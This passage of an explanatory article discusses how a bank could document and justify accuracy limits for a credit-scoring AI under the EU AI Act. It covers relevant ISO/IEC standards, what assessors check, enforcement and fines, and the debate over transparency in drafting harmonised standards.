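| Monitoring | The bank counts withheld scores every week and checks the officers' decisions every quarter |

The failed test makes this entry more convincing because it shows that the limit was strict enough to reject a version of the system, and an assessor can see what the bank did about it. If every system had passed every test the first time, an assessor couldn't tell from the file whether the bank had chosen its limits to fit the results.

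The bank can take methods and vocabulary from existing documents by ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. The Luxembourg list includes ISO/IEC 22989 on terminology, the 5259 series on data quality and TS 12791 on unwanted bias in classification and regression. By citing them, the bank avoids having to invent its own definitions and shows that others accept its methods.

The bank has to check whether each document fits its system. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and a draft of its third part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, explains how to assess robustness with statistical methods. If the bank's model consists of decision trees, the bank can use at most the general approach. Tamponi and colleagues also find the first part of the series highly generic.

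ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for AI, describes a management system. The Commission examined whether it could cover the quality management duty in Article 17 and concluded that it was unsuitable, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. A company typically manages risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to other people. The bank can reuse procedures from a certified system, but it can't treat the certificate as proof that it complies with Article 17.

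### What an assessor would look for

No provision contains an assessor's checklist. The following items come from what Articles 9 to 15, Article 17 and Annex IV require a provider to do:

- an intended purpose that matches the bank's instructions and internal guidance
- a reason for each metric and limit that mentions the people whom errors would harm
- proof that the bank set each limit before the test
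- a description of the test data and their gaps, such as the missing refused applicants
- results with margins of error, including results for relevant groups
- failed tests, and what the bank changed afterwards
- proof that the tested version is the one in use
- limits on how far performance may decline, and the smallest decline that monitoring can detect
- evidence that the people overseeing the system can do what the bank expects of them
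- the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, and the reasons.

An assessor short of time could trace one figure, such as the declared recall of 70%, back through the file. The test report should refer to the data, the model version and the decision to treat recall as a relevant metric. If any of these records is missing, the bank can't prove the figure, even if it is correct.

The assessor also needs to look for missing risks, because a file can justify every limit it contains and still omit the risk of a recession. Comparing the bank's list with incidents at other lenders, or with a published catalogue of AI risks, would reveal these gaps better than checking the entries one by one.

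### Who enforces the requirements

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Under the 2026 amendment, an equality body that needs a system's documentation for its work can also obtain it through the market surveillance authority.

The amendment gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose AI model. Suppose an AI developer built a credit scorer on its own model and licensed the scorer to the bank. The AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the bank. If the scorer's performance fell, the AI Office would examine whether it still met Article 15, and the national authority would examine whether the bank had monitored it.

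The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give it access to a system. It can also make a company's commitments legally binding. If, to end an investigation, the developer promised to keep recall above 65%, the AI Office could enforce that figure, and the developer would then have a numerical limit in place of Article 15's open wording.

The maximum fines are in Article 99:

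| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for a system that breached Article 15. Article 99(4) covers such breaches indirectly, by listing Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their systems meet all the high-risk requirements.

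For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower amount applies. The amendment extended this rule, except for fines over banned practices, to small mid-caps, which are companies too big to count as medium-sized but not big enough to count as large. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million, the maximum fine for breaching Article 15 fell from €15 million to €3.6 million.

Authorities must consider the circumstances, including whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and which technical and organisational measures it took. An authority could consider a bank's limit too low even if the bank had justified it carefully. The bank's file would be good evidence against negligence, though it would not make the system compliant.

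### Who should make the choices

EU product law has left technical detail to standards since 1985. The main argument for this open wording is that it stays applicable as technology changes. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Article 15 can apply to a credit scorer built on a language model without amendment. A minimum accuracy figure set in 2021 would probably now be too low for some systems and meaningless for others.

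Critics answer that someone still has to make the decisions the legislator leaves out. A committee can rely largely on engineering to decide how strong a toy's battery cover must be. But deciding how many reliable borrowers a bank may turn away to avoid one default is a judgement about fairness, as are the other choices involved in measuring accuracy. The bank currently makes that judgement itself and then assesses its own reasons.

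Defenders can reply that the bank doesn't have the last word, since an authority can reject its limits and a court can review the authority's decision. That is true of any system that comes under scrutiny, but the safeguard is weaker for the many systems that nobody will examine.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the standards committee's drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants name their clients and minutes become public. It relied on *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Under *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the public interest can require the Commission to disclose such standards.

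The Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus, and that it supervises this work without writing the content. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and afterwards the Parliament or a member state can object. Anyone can comment on a draft during public consultation. In the Commission's view, the duty of openness applies only to cited standards, not to drafts and minutes.

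The Commission also cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This only partly answers the complaint. An "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, and the Commission acknowledged that it has no official statistics on whom the experts represent. Head counts are also a poor guide to who has the time to write drafts. But the committee needs people who know how companies build and test these systems, and many of those people work in industry.

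The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, she asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work, but she encouraged it to press them for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions.

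Anjinho's office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act. More openness would let outsiders see who argued for a weak test or a lenient limit, but it would not give them a vote. New procedures could also slow the committee down, which matters to a bank that needs a standard by December 2027. Publishing affiliations and minutes should take little time, but changing the committee's membership could take much longer.

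In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Act from the opposite direction, arguing that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo also argues that the 2026 amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time. On stable performance, this criticism of the amendment is largely right. Article 15 was left unchanged, so the bank will face the same undefined words in 2027 as it would have in 2026.

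The verdict is too harsh for the amendment as a whole, because it also narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery to its own law and reduced some fines. Extra time can also be valuable if it leads to usable standards, which was one of the legislator's stated reasons for the delay. It is not yet clear whether it will do so for accuracy and robustness.

Tamponi and colleagues propose changing the standards themselves. General standards would define shared terms and principles, and standards for particular fields would identify the relevant risks at each stage of a system's life and guide providers to suitable methods. A regularly updated repository would collect these methods, along with benchmarks and experience from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. Providers could add new methods and report what they had learned.

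The general layer might require the bank to list disturbances and justify its choices. The credit layer could name blank fields, outdated register data and recessions, and the repository could hold tested ways of simulating them. Banks would then not each have to work out the same list alone, and the repository could change faster than a formal standard.

The plan would also require more documents from a system that has struggled to finish the first set. If the repository's methods were not cited in the Official Journal, following them would create no presumption of conformity. Large companies would probably contribute the most methods, so the concern about their influence would return unless an independent reviewer checked the entries. A layer for credit scoring could standardise how banks measure wrongful refusals, but its drafters would still have to decide whether to set a maximum.
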